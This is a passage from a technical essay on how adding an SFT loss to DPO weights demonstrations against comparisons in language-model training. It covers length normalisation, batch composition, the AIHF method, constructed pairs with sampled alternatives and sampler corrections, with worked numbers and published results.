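If both texts have $T$ tokens, averaging is ordinary DPO with $\kappa = \kappa'/T$. The division happens inside the sigmoid, so it changes the predicted probability and not just the weight of the comparison. For example, if the summed log-ratios of two 200-token answers differ by 20 and κ = 0.1, the scaled gap is 2, and the predicted probability that the judge picks the better answer is 88%. Dividing by 200 inside the sigmoid, with the same coefficient, reduces the gap to 0.01 and the probability to 50.2%. Dividing the loss by 200 instead would leave the probability at 88%.

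Developers compensate for averaging over tokens by using a larger coefficient. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies its original coefficient of 0.05 by a reference length, which is the median across training comparisons of the two answers' average length. A median of 300 tokens would give a coefficient of 15. When both answers have the reference length, the normalised gap times the new coefficient equals the ordinary gap times 0.05.

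At other lengths, the two losses assume different amounts of noise. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, uses a coefficient of 5, which corresponds to a κ of 0.1 for two 50-token answers and 0.01 for two 500-token answers. If the reward is defined as a fixed multiple of the summed log-ratio, the judges' β is inversely proportional to length, so they are ten times less sensitive to the total reward of the 500-token answers than to that of the 50-token answers.

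This assumption weakens saturation. In the ±1 example with θ = 0.5, suppose judges have a β of 1 for texts of 100 positions and 0.1 for texts of 1,000. The information in a random comparison of the longer texts then rises from 0.23 to 1.0, which is more than the 0.65 for the shorter texts. Typical reward gaps grow only as $\sqrt{T}$, so dividing by $T$ overcorrects. The calculation is valid only if judges are this much noisier on long texts. A developer could check this by measuring how often judges agree with one another on long and short pairs.

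### Total reward and average reward

If the two texts in a comparison differ in length, dividing by length can also reverse the predicted preference. Suppose the polite email has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of 10, and the curt one has 20 tokens and a log-ratio of 4. The polite email has the higher total, but the curt one has the higher average, 0.2 per token against 0.1. Ordinary DPO with $\kappa = 0.1$ predicts that the judge prefers the polite email 65% of the time. The length-normalised loss with $\kappa' = 6$, which is 0.1 times the mean of the two lengths, predicts 35%.

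Proponents of averaging consider the sum biased. *Limite 1B* argues that summed gaps grow with the number of tokens, so when two texts differ in length, the reward gap between them partly reflects length rather than quality. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) likewise attributes DPO's bias toward needlessly long answers to an implicit reward that tends to rise with length. This concern is reasonable if the extra tokens are padding. But when the longer email is better because it names a new date, the extra tokens add value that averaging can hide.

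In 2026, Huang and colleagues tested length normalisation as a variant of their attention-weighted DPO, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They raised the coefficient from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate for dividing by length. This factor of 400 is close to the average answer lengths in their data (357 tokens for preferred answers and 366 for rejected ones), so the noise level for a typical pair changed little.

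| Test | Without length normalisation | With length normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.1% | 44.6% |

All three tests use a language model to judge chat quality. Normalising helped slightly on the one measure that adjusts for length and hurt on the others. Huang and colleagues speculate that the normalised loss maximises the average reward per token even when this lowers the total reward of the answer. They tried the variant on only one model.

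The paper's results for other methods also complicate the explanation. SimPO divides by length too, and on the same model it beat DPO on both AlpacaEval measures and by one point on Arena-Hard, but lost on MT-Bench. SimPO also differs from DPO in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of dividing by length. The evidence doesn't show that doing so generally makes a model better or worse.

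Dividing by length inside the sigmoid also causes a problem for a joint fit. The likelihood of a demonstration depends on the total log-probability of the text. If the comparisons define reward as the average log-ratio per token, the two kinds of data no longer share a reward when lengths vary, but adding their log-likelihoods assumes that they do.

The same ambiguity affects the KL penalty. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) divides its KL penalty for departing from a teacher model by the length of the answer. A coefficient of 1 on this averaged penalty equals a coefficient of 1/200 on the summed penalty for a 200-token answer, and 1/400 for a 400-token answer. Coefficients from two papers are comparable only if both sum or both average.

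### What training libraries do

According to their documentation, current libraries sum over tokens by default on the comparison side. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers an open-source library for this kind of training, lists the ordinary DPO loss, "sigmoid", as the default. TRL's *DPO Trainer* page also lists an option, "sigmoid_norm", that divides by the number of tokens. Twinkle, another library, also computes its DPO loss from the log-probabilities of whole texts and normalises by length only for SimPO. Its examples set the coefficient to 0.1 for DPO and 2.0 for SimPO.

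The treatment of demonstrations is less clear. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* page gives the SFT loss of one text as a sum over its tokens. That formula doesn't show how the code combines the texts in a batch, which determines their weight. Published methods average in different ways. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) averages the SFT loss within each text, while *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (Song, Shi and colleagues, 2026) began with the mean over all tokens in a batch.

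A developer who adds the losses therefore can't tell from the loss weights alone how much a demonstration counts relative to a comparison. TRL also supports adding an SFT loss to DPO, and its documentation includes a recipe with a weight of 0.8 on the DPO loss, 1.0 on the SFT loss and 0.2 on a third. With these settings, a 200-token demonstration has 1.25 times the weight of a comparison if the SFT loss is summed over tokens, but only 1/160 of the weight of a comparison if the loss is averaged over the tokens in each text.

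This is easy to overlook because a constant divisor often has little effect on SFT alone. Common optimisers such as AdamW divide each step by a running measure of the gradient's size, so halving every gradient hardly changes the steps. But when a developer adds two losses together, dividing only one of them still changes their relative weight.

The effect on individual tokens is just as large. In DPO, the gradient on each comparison token's log-probability has a coefficient of $\kappa(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the preferred text wins. This coefficient is 0.05 when $\kappa$ is 0.1 and the model is undecided. A demonstration token's coefficient under the sum is 1, which is 20 times as large. Averaging over all tokens in the batch of 50- and 500-token demonstrations reduces this to 1/275. The comparison token's coefficient is then about 14 times the demonstration token's,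 although the data and the models of writer and judge have not changed.

### How batch composition changes the weights

The mean over all tokens treats demonstrations equally within a batch, but the divisor changes from one batch to the next. In a batch of two, a 50-token demonstration has a weight of 1/50 if the other text also has 50 tokens, and 1/275 if the other text has 500. For a 500-token demonstration, the corresponding weights are 1/275 and 1/500. Short texts are therefore more likely to be in batches with small divisors.

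If a data set contains equal numbers of both lengths and the batches are random, the average weight of a short demonstration exceeds that of a long one by these factors:

| Demonstrations per batch | Weight of a short text relative to a long one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 1.3 |
| 64 | 1.03 |

With one text per batch, averaging over all tokens in the batch is the same as averaging within each text. With 64 texts per batch, the bias almost disappears.

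Gradient accumulation can bring back the imbalance between short and long texts. A developer whose hardware has too little memory for a full batch may split it into groups, compute a gradient for each and add the gradients up before taking a step. An example from Hugging Face builds a batch of 32 from eight groups of four. If the developer divides each group's loss by that group's token count, a short demonstration has 1.9 times the weight of a long one, as in a batch of four. Dividing by the token count of the whole batch instead reduces the ratio to 1.05. Lambert warns that accumulation can also reverse the balance between short and long texts.

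Sorting texts by length has a similar effect. Developers often put texts of similar length in the same batch to avoid wasting computation on padding. The mean over all tokens in such a batch behaves much like the per-text mean, whatever the batch size, because the divisor grows with the length of the texts.

Song and colleagues measured the consequences in a model with 87 million parameters that predicts speech tokens. In random batches of 64 sequences, the total token count had a standard deviation of 3.8% of the mean. Grouping sequences by length raised the standard deviation to 31%. A token in the shortest quarter of the sequences then had, on average, 2.9 times the weight of one in the longest quarter.

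They grouped sequences by length for the first pass through the data and shuffled them afterwards. With the mean over all tokens, grouping lowered the model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss per token, from 31.86 to 31.68. When they divided by a fixed number instead of the token count, the grouped runs were worse by a statistically insignificant 0.02. The apparent benefit of grouping therefore seems to have come from how dividing by the token count weighted the tokens, not from the grouping itself.

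The improvement was only about half a percent, but it was consistent across eight pairs of runs. Song and colleagues had no comparisons in the objective, so they didn't measure the balance between demonstrations and comparisons. In a joint objective, the same changes in the divisor would also change that balance from step to step. A developer who switched to grouped batches only for speed could shift the balance without changing any loss weight.

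### The case for each rule

Summing over tokens is correct if the model of the writers is correct. The sum counts each demonstration as one observation, as the joint likelihood requires, and with plenty of data no other weighting gives a more precise estimate. A long demonstration may still have a large effect, but under this model that effect is justified because its tokens contain more decisions.

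The argument for averaging is that the model of the writers is never quite correct. When token losses are summed, a 500-token demonstration contributes ten times as many token gradients as a 50-token one, so a few long, unusual texts can dominate the fit. Lambert notes that the per-text mean is intuitively appealing because developers care about whole answers, not individual tokens. A text whose tokens partly repeat the same evidence should also get less weight than summing gives it.

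But that argument rarely justifies dividing by the full length. In the earlier example, 200 correlated tokens were equivalent to 9.6 independent ones, so the data weight should be 9.6/200, or about 1/21. The sum gives such a text about 21 times too much weight, while the per-text mean gives it about a tenth of what it should have.

The mean over all tokens keeps the relative weights of the sum if batches are large and random. It also keeps the loss at a similar size whatever the text length, which helps explain its appeal for stable training. In a joint fit, however, it makes the weight of the demonstrations depend on their average length. Doubling the length of every demonstration halves that weight, even if the extra tokens contain no new decisions.

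Dividing by a fixed length exactly preserves the relative weights that summing gives, and batching does not affect it. The divisor is a single explicit data weight that a developer can set and report. This makes it the most transparent of the three divisions for balancing demonstrations against comparisons, although a divisor such as the maximum text length is no more likely to be the right weight than any other number.

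## What happens when the two losses are added in language-model training

Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), the method of Li and colleagues, fits one reward to demonstrations and comparisons by adding their log-likelihoods:

$$\max_r \;\; w_1\, L_{\text{dem}}(r) + L_{\text{comp}}(r)$$

$L_{\text{dem}}$ and $L_{\text{comp}}$ are the average log-likelihoods of a demonstration and a comparison, and $w_1$ is a data weight. A demonstration's probability is its probability under the language model that would be optimal for the reward $r$ with a KL penalty. A single reward therefore determines what writers produce, what judges prefer and how the trained model behaves.

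Because both terms are averages, $w_1$ also has to account for the sizes of the two data sets. Every observation enters the Boltzmann likelihood once, so $w_1$ is the number of demonstrations divided by the number of comparisons. Li and colleagues use that weighting in their theoretical analysis. For their largest experiment, with 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons, it would give a $w_1$ of 3.4.

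Adding the losses gives a different result from training on demonstrations first and comparisons second. For a finite list of options, Li and colleagues show that training in sequence adds the reward implied by the demonstrations to the reward fitted to the comparisons. Suppose 73% of writers and 73% of judges favour the polite email over the curt one, and κ is 1. Each source then implies a reward gap of about 1. Adding the losses keeps that gap and predicts the polite email 73% of the time, while training in sequence doubles the gap and produces the polite email 88% of the time.

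Training in sequence also prevents a large number of demonstrations from outweighing a few comparisons, so this problem arises mainly when a developer adds the losses. In the earlier example with 100 evenly split demonstrations and ten comparisons split six to four, adding the losses gave an estimate of 51%. Training in sequence gives 60%, the same as the comparisons alone.

### From all texts to a pair

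Li and colleagues derive the comparison likelihood from the demonstration likelihood. They start with the optimal model under the KL penalty, which gives each text a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\kappa)$, and then suppose that only two texts are available. In the Boltzmann model, removing options leaves the odds between the remaining ones unchanged, a property known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The partition function cancels, and the judge prefers $y_w$ with probability

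$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)}$$

This judge chooses exactly as a writer limited to the same two texts would, so it also favors text that is more probable under the reference model. In an earlier example, the curt email was ten times as probable as the polite one under the reference model, but its reward was one unit lower. At β = 1, a judge who considers only the reward picks the curt email 27% of the time. A judge derived by restricting the writer's choice picks it 79% of the time, because its formula also includes the reference probabilities.

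Li and colleagues recover the usual comparison formula by assuming a reference model that gives every text the same probability. But the reference model in their KL penalty is the initial language model, which is far from uniform, so in practice it influences the writers but not the judges.

That inconsistency is probably an improvement. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) computed the probabilities that three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave to the texts in UltraFeedback. Even a version already trained on preferences gave the rejected text a higher probability in about 45% of pairs. The log-probabilities of two long texts can easily differ by 20, so a judge who followed them would often be almost certain to choose the rejected text. Some of these errors occur because longer texts tend to be less probable,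 whereas human judges don't reject a text merely because it is long.

### A missing temperature

AIHF alternates between improving the language model under the current reward and updating the reward. For the reward update, it takes a demonstration $y_E$, a text $y_A$ sampled from the current model, and a comparison. The step is

$$w_1 \big(\nabla r(y_E) - \nabla r(y_A)\big) + \big(1 - \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))\big)\big(\nabla r(y_w) - \nabla r(y_l)\big)$$

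The demonstration term keeps its coefficient of $w_1$ throughout training, while saturation shrinks the comparison term.

The KL coefficient κ acts as a temperature in this model, but the printed formulas omit it in two places, the first being the comparison likelihood. Restricting the choice set should give $\sigma\big((r(y_w) - r(y_l))/\kappa\big)$, and the paper's background section has a formula of this kind, but the joint objective uses $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$. The printed objective therefore gives writers a rationality coefficient of 1/κ and judges one of 1, although the derivation starts by assuming that judges are as sensitive to reward as writers.

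The second omission is in the gradient of the demonstration term. The proof in the appendix correctly includes a factor of 1/κ, but this factor is missing from the lemma in the main text and from the update rule. The printed rule therefore maximises an objective in which the demonstrations have a data weight of $w_1\kappa$. At κ = 0.1, a nominal weight of 1 acts as a weight of 0.1.

These two omissions don't cancel, because the first changes the assumed behaviour of the judges and the second changes the data weight of the demonstrations. Neither matters at κ = 1, the value in the paper's numerical examples. At any other value, a developer who copies the update rule would balance the two losses differently from how the objective appears to specify.

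### Experiments that favour demonstrations

Li and colleagues compare AIHF with DPO, with the usual sequence of SFT, reward fitting and reinforcement learning, and with Direct AIHF, their simpler variant of AIHF. Direct AIHF has no separate reward model and minimises $w_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$. Zeng and colleagues describe it as the same as an existing method, Regularized Preference Optimization.

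In one set of experiments, Li and colleagues used a model with a billion parameters and Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless answers. Their demonstrations were 10,000 answers that judges had preferred. A separate reward model scored the results, and the scores given here are averages over three runs.

| Method | Score, 5,000 comparisons | Score, 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
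| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Doubling the comparisons raised the usual sequence's score by 0.19 and AIHF's by only 0.02. The 0.02 gain is well within the variation between runs. Demonstrations dominating the AIHF reward would explain this result, but there are other possible explanations. AIHF averages the comparison loss over the data set, so at a fixed $w_1$ more comparisons make that average more accurate without giving it more weight. The scores may also have reached a ceiling.

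AIHF also did better on simulated robots and on writing positive film reviews. For both tasks, Li and colleagues built the data so that the demonstrations were better than anything in the comparisons. For a hopping robot, the demonstrations had an average true reward of 3,560, while the comparisons averaged 3,025 for preferred behaviours and 2,345 for rejected ones. A fit that gives demonstrations a lot of weight should do well here. The results are good evidence that discarding high-quality demonstrations is wasteful, but they don't show how much weight demonstrations should have when the comparisons include texts that are just as good.

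### The 7-billion-parameter experiment

For their largest test, Li and colleagues took demonstrations from UltraChat and comparisons from UltraFeedback. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that, as Zeng and colleagues note, had already been fine-tuned on UltraChat, so the demonstrations contained little new material. When a model already fits its demonstrations, their gradients mostly cancel, so the demonstration term would do more to keep the model close to its current behavior than to teach it anything new.

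Li and colleagues scored the trained models on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. AIHF averaged 64.75%, and DPO averaged 63.19%. They also varied $w_1$ in Direct AIHF. The table gives the average across all six tests and the scores on the two that changed most: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | $w_1$ | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average of six |
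|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 42.96% | 39.88% | 59.46% |
| DPO | 0 | 53.17% | 39.20% | 63.19% |
| Direct AIHF | 0.0001 | 60.03% | 39.80% | 64.28% |
| Direct AIHF | 0.001 | 58.73% | 36.84% | 63.80% |
| Direct AIHF | 0.01 | 57.55% | 36.61% | 63.46% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the benefit of joint learning is robust, since all three weights beat DPO. However, the average score falls as $w_1$ rises, by 0.82 points over a hundredfold increase. The whole drop comes from TruthfulQA and GSM8K. On the other four tests taken together, scores were slightly higher with the largest weight than with the smallest. The paper gives no error bars for these runs, and differences this small could be noise.

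The weights tested are between 340 and 34,000 times smaller than 3.4, the value implied by the likelihood. The experiment therefore cannot show whether demonstrations overwhelm comparisons at a weight around 1.

The result at the smallest demonstration weight is also hard to explain, because the weight is so small. If κ was 0.1, a common choice for DPO, each token of the preferred text in a comparison starts with a coefficient of 0.05, while each demonstration token has a coefficient of 0.0001. The comparison's coefficient would fall to 0.0001 only after the model predicted the verdict with 99.9% confidence. Yet Direct AIHF at this weight beat DPO by nearly 7 points on TruthfulQA, which accounts for the entire difference between their average scores. Either a very small weight on demonstrations has a surprisingly specific effect, or the two runs differed in some other way.

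These coefficients are correct only if the code sums the SFT loss over tokens. The published formula uses a sum, but the code may differ. If the code averages over tokens instead, the demonstration coefficient for a 200-token text is another 200 times smaller.

The reward model from AIHF gives a more direct test of what demonstrations add. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better text in a pair higher, it averaged 72.63%, compared with 71.15% for a reward model fitted to comparisons alone. Its reasoning score was higher, at 76.75% compared with 69.22%, but its scores in both chat categories were slightly lower. Zeng and colleagues report that, in this fit, they paired each demonstration with an answer from the starting model, which served as the rejected text. Each demonstration's choice set therefore had two members, so the result doesn't test the likelihood over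 all texts.

### The noise levels implied by SFT plus DPO

Direct AIHF has the mismatch between the SFT and DPO losses described earlier. At κ = 0.1, the fit amounts to assuming that writers are ten times as sensitive to reward as judges are.

This mismatch makes the two losses conflict even when writers and judges agree. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to the polite and curt emails, and 73 of 100 writers and 73 of 100 judges choose the polite one. With κ = 1, the joint fit predicts 73% for both groups. With κ = 0.1, it predicts that 75% of writers and 53% of judges choose the polite email. Giving the comparisons more weight can't fix both predictions, because a model that correctly predicted 73% for the judges would have to predict 99.995% for the writers.

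Fisher information depends on the square of β. When writers and judges choose between the same two texts and neither's choice is predictable, a writer's choice has $1/\kappa^2$ times as much information as a judge's, or 100 times as much at κ = 0.1. Both choice sets have two members, so this advantage comes entirely from the assumed difference in noise.

With larger choice sets, the noise also affects saturation. The table uses the earlier example, in which a text has $T$ positions, each worth θ or −θ, to compare a demonstration with a random comparison. θ is in units of the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so writers have a β of 1 and judges have a β of κ. The reference model gives every text the same probability. The ratios are calculated from the formulas.

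| θ | Positions | Information ratio, κ = 1 | Information ratio, κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 120 | 215 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 3,400 | 790 |

A low κ weakens every undecided comparison, but it also keeps more comparisons undecided because it shrinks the gap that the judge is assumed to see. For short texts or small θ, the first effect is stronger and demonstrations gain influence. For long texts with well-separated rewards, the second effect is stronger and demonstrations lose influence, although each one still has several hundred times the information of a random comparison.

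### When the demonstration is the winner of a comparison

Many developers who add an SFT loss to DPO have no separate demonstrations, so they apply the loss to the preferred text in each comparison, usually to stabilise training. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it doesn't change if both texts become less probable by the same factor. The added SFT loss penalises any drop in the preferred text's probability.

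Yuan and colleagues tested this combination on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, mainly as a baseline for their own variant of DPO. They tried SFT weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and found that 0.03 worked best.

| Training | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, raw | Preferred text more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO plus SFT, weight 0.03 | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |

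The last column is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred text the higher probability. That share barely changed, and the raw win rate didn't change. The 1.8-point gain on the length-adjusted measure is probably an overestimate, because Yuan and colleagues used the same test to choose the best of five weights.

They stopped at an SFT weight of 0.5 because the two loss terms were then about equal at the start of training, and they wanted the SFT loss to remain a regulariser. The code almost certainly averages the SFT loss over tokens, although the paper writes it as the log-probability of the whole text. At the start of training, the trained model equals the reference model, so the DPO loss is 0.69. If half the SFT loss was about the same size, the SFT loss was about 1.4 nats. That is a normal loss for one token, but for a whole text of 200 tokens it would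 require the model to predict each token with 99.3% probability.

Equal losses can have unequal gradients. The baseline in this comparison matches a DPO run that used κ = 0.01, so the sweep probably used that value too. If so, the DPO coefficient on each token of the preferred text starts at 0.005. For a 200-token text, the SFT coefficient at a weight of 0.5 is 0.0025, half of DPO's. At the best weight, 0.03, it is 0.00015.

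Even that small push could matter over a long enough training run. At κ = 0.01 and θ = 0, a demonstration in the example with $T$ positions carries as much information as 20,000 random comparisons. Multiplied by a data weight of 0.03/200, its pull equals that of three comparisons. The DPO gradient is much larger at first because a low κ puts the DPO loss's optimum far from the reference model, but the loss holds the model there only weakly. Yuan and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data, which probably ended long before the two gradients could balance, so the starting gradients are likely the better guide to what happened.

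Using the preferred text as a demonstration also misstates what its author or judge chose, because the SFT loss treats the text as a choice from all possible texts. They chose it over one alternative, or at most three in UltraFeedback, where each prompt has four answers.

The ±1 example shows how much difference this makes. Take 100 positions, a true θ of 0.5, κ = 1 and random pairs. A writer's demonstration would have positions that sum to 46 on average. The winner of a random pair has a sum of about 5.5, because the better of two mediocre texts is still mediocre. With plenty of data, the fitted value of θ depends strongly on how the losses combine:

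| Data in the fit | Fitted θ |
|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 0.50 |
| Comparisons, plus winners as demonstrations at a weight of 1/200 | 0.36 |
| Comparisons, plus winners as demonstrations at a weight of 1 | 0.08 |
| Winners as demonstrations only | 0.055 |

At full weight, the SFT loss almost erases the judges' information about the strength of the reward. It pulls the model towards the source of the pairs, whose texts are on average no better than random. This is a reason to keep the SFT weight small when the data contain no real demonstrations, and it fits the low optimum that Yuan and colleagues found. We can infer little from it about the right weight for texts that skilled people wrote. The same problem affects Li and colleagues' billion-parameter experiments, where the demonstrations were also answers that judges had preferred.

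### Published weights on one scale

The table converts published SFT weights to the weight of one 200-token demonstration relative to one comparison. In the Boltzmann likelihood, this ratio is 1. For Li and colleagues, the conversion also accounts for the 3.4 demonstrations per comparison in their data. The last row is the TRL recipe described earlier.

| Setting | Published weight | If the code sums tokens | If the code averages tokens |
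|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, best | 0.0001 | 1/34,000 | 1/6,800,000 |
| Li and colleagues, largest | 0.01 | 1/340 | 1/68,000 |
| Yuan and colleagues, best | 0.03 | 1/33 | 1/6,700 |
| Yuan and colleagues, largest | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/400 |
| TRL recipe | 1.0 to 0.8 | 1.25 | 1/160 |

The last column almost certainly applies to Yuan and colleagues, in which case their best setting gives an SFT text 1/6,700 of the weight of a comparison. If Li and colleagues sum over tokens, their best weight is about a fifth of that, which would be reasonable agreement given the different models, data and tests. If they average over tokens, it is about a thousandth of Yuan and colleagues' weight, and the demonstrations can hardly have affected the model.

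Neither sweep tests separately written demonstrations at close to the weight that the joint likelihood gives them. Both gave their best result at a low weight, but Yuan and colleagues reused preferred texts, and Li and colleagues reused demonstrations that the starting model had already learned. A clean test would start from a model that had seen neither data set, raise the summed SFT weight in steps from 0.0001 to 1 or beyond, and measure at each step how well the model predicts held-out choices by both writers and judges.

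## Replacing the set of all texts with a few sampled alternatives

A developer can also change the balance by giving each demonstration a smaller choice set. The developer samples a text from a language model, pairs it with the demonstration and labels the demonstration as better. No judge has looked at either text, so the developer is assuming that the demonstration writers do better than the model. The developer then fits the reward model to this pair as if it were a judged comparison.

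With $K-1$ sampled texts $y'_1, \dots, y'_{K-1}$, the loss on a demonstration $y_E$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(y_E))}{\exp(\beta\, r(y_E)) + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \exp(\beta\, r(y'_k))}$$

and the gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$\nabla \log P(y_E) = \beta\,(1-p)\,\big(g(y_E) - \bar g\big)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of the demonstration and $\bar g$ is the average reward gradient of the sampled texts, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The same formula holds for the set of all texts, but there $p$ is something like $10^{-87}$, so the factor $1-p$ stays at 1 throughout training. In a small set $p$ can approach 1, and the demonstration then saturates like a comparison.

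A choice among $K$ options can supply at most $\log K$ nats of information. This limit is 0.69 nats for a pair, 2.08 for a text and seven sampled alternatives, and 2,303 for the set of all 200-token texts.

### Labels without a judge in Atari

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used an early version in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine video games, using demonstrations and comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In some runs, they also paired each clip from the initial comparisons with a random clip from a demonstration and labelled the demonstration clip as better. Each initial comparison had two clips, so it produced two extra labels. On the largest schedule, 500 initial comparisons produced 1,000 extra labels, compared with 6,800 labels from the annotator. The annotator was usually a program that knew the true score.

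Without the extra labels, the demonstrations trained the agent directly but were not used to fit the reward. This usually beat pure imitation, except in the game Private Eye, where the comparisons seriously damaged performance without the extra labels.

In another game, Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that the expert played too poorly, since Enduro was the only game in which the trained agents beat humans in every condition. They built the extra labels only from clips recorded at the start of training. If they had kept pairing the expert's clips with clips from the improving agent, many of the Enduro labels would have been false.

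### What the label measures

Let $\pi_E(y)$ be the probability that the writers produce a text $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the sampler does. Given two texts, one from each source, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $y$ is the demonstration:

$$P(y \text{ is the demonstration}) = \sigma\!\left( \log \frac{\pi_E(y)}{q(y)} - \log \frac{\pi_E(y')}{q(y')} \right)$$

The best-fitting scaled reward $\beta\, r(y)$ is therefore $\log(\pi_E(y)/q(y))$ plus a constant. It measures how much more often the writers produce a text than the sampler does, which can differ greatly from how good the text is.

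Suppose 73% of writers send the polite email and the rest send the curt one. At $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of 0.99 between the two emails describes this behavior. If we instead estimate the gap by pairing each email sent with a sampled alternative, the result depends on how we sample the alternatives.

| Sampler sends the polite email | Fitted reward gap | Predicted share of judges who prefer it |
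|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 73% |
| 73% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | −1.20 | 23% |

If the model is already more polite than the people who wrote the demonstrations, the pairs train the reward to favour curtness. This is because most of the informative pairs contain a curt demonstration and a polite sample, with the demonstration labelled as better.

In the earlier ±1 example, each of 100 positions is worth θ or −θ, and the true θ is 0.5. If the sampler matches the writers, the loss on a constructed pair has a curvature of about 0.7 at θ = 0.5. This is close to the 0.65 of a random comparison and far below the 79 of an ordinary demonstration, so the demonstration data no longer far outweigh the comparisons. But half the labels on constructed pairs favour the text with the lower reward, and a joint fit to equal numbers of constructed pairs and random comparisons gives a θ of about 0.07.

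### Correcting for the sampler

The bias disappears if the loss scores each text by $\beta\, r(y) - \log q(y)$ instead of $\beta\, r(y)$. The economist Daniel McFadden introduced this correction in the 1970s for choices among more options than a computer could list, such as homes in a city. With the correction, the task is to identify which text the writer wrote rather than which text is better. The correction is easy to apply with a language model, which can compute the probability $q(y)$ of any text.

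Whether the developer has to add the correction depends on the assumed model of how writers choose. If writers choose among texts weighted by a reference model, and the alternatives are sampled from that same model, then $\pi_E(y)/q(y)$ is already proportional to $\exp(\beta\, r(y))$, and the loss recovers the right reward without the correction.

A corrected pair can keep much of the demonstration's original influence. The table shows the pair's Fisher information about θ in the ±1 example for samplers of different quality.

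| Choice set of the demonstration | Positions the sampler gets right | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration and one random text | 50% | 0.007 |
| Demonstration and one sample | 62% | 2.5 |
| Demonstration and one sample | 69% | 22 |
| Demonstration and one sample | 73%, like the writers | 39 |
| All texts | – | 79 |

When the sampler draws texts from the same distribution as the writers, a choice set of $K$ options keeps a fraction $1 - 1/K$ of the information. This is because each option is equally likely to be the demonstration, and the variance among $K$ random draws is on average $1 - 1/K$ of the full variance. A choice set of two therefore keeps half the information, so a corrected pair can still be worth 60 random comparisons.

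The cap of $\log K$ nats doesn't prevent this imbalance. If θ is already known to within about 0.1, the best pair in the table gives less than 0.2 nats, well below the two-member cap of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The imbalance is removed by treating the pair as a judgement of quality, which saturates as the reward gap grows, or by using alternatives so poor that anyone could tell them from the demonstration. Cutting the choice set to two members isn't enough by itself.

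### Estimating the sum over all texts

Sampling can also be used to compute the original demonstration likelihood without changing the choice set. The AIHF update of Li and colleagues samples a single text from the current model and uses it in place of the average over all texts. The update uses the same two texts as a constructed pair would, but it lacks the factor $1-p$, so the demonstration keeps its full weight.

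The samples have to be fresh, because if training continues against old ones, the reward gap between them and the demonstrations can grow without limit. Brown and colleagues describe this problem in an older method of the same kind. Its loss has no lower bound, so they had to fix the number of training passes in advance.

Another approach estimates the partition function itself. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, define the probability of a demonstration as a Boltzmann choice among all texts, with a score $s(y)$ and a temperature $\tau$. They draw alternatives from the original model, using added instructions that encourage bad answers, and divide each exponentiated score by the probability of drawing that text:

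$$\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} \exp\big(s(y')/\tau\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim q}\!\left[ \frac{\exp(s(y')/\tau)}{q(y')} \right]$$

A handful of samples gives a noisy estimate of this sum, and dividing by that estimate biases the gradient. Guo and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the estimate for each prompt, since using only the latest samples gave much worse results. They report that their method, DFT, uses no preference comparisons yet beats SFT and performs about as well as SFT followed by preference training.

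DFT's gains may not come from a better estimate of the full likelihood. In one version, the score is the model's own log-probability of the text. At $\tau = 1$, the exact sum over all texts is then 1 for any parameters, so the loss reduces to ordinary SFT. Any effect the sampled texts have on training at that setting comes from error in estimating the sum.

The other version divides the log-probability by the text's length. Suppose the tokens of a gibberish string have an average log-probability of −15 nats. At $\tau = 1$ the string has a weight of $e^{-15}$, and there are nearly $10^{1000}$ such strings of 200 tokens, so gibberish dominates the exact sum. Samples from a language model would practically never include gibberish, so DFT with this score in effect compares the demonstration with plausible bad answers. These are probably a more useful choice set than the set of all texts in the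 formula.

Estimating the sum also requires a sampler close to the fitted model. In the ±1 example at θ = 0.5, estimating it with a standard error of 10% takes about 25 billion random texts, but only about 120 texts from a sampler that gets 69% of positions right.

### Self-play

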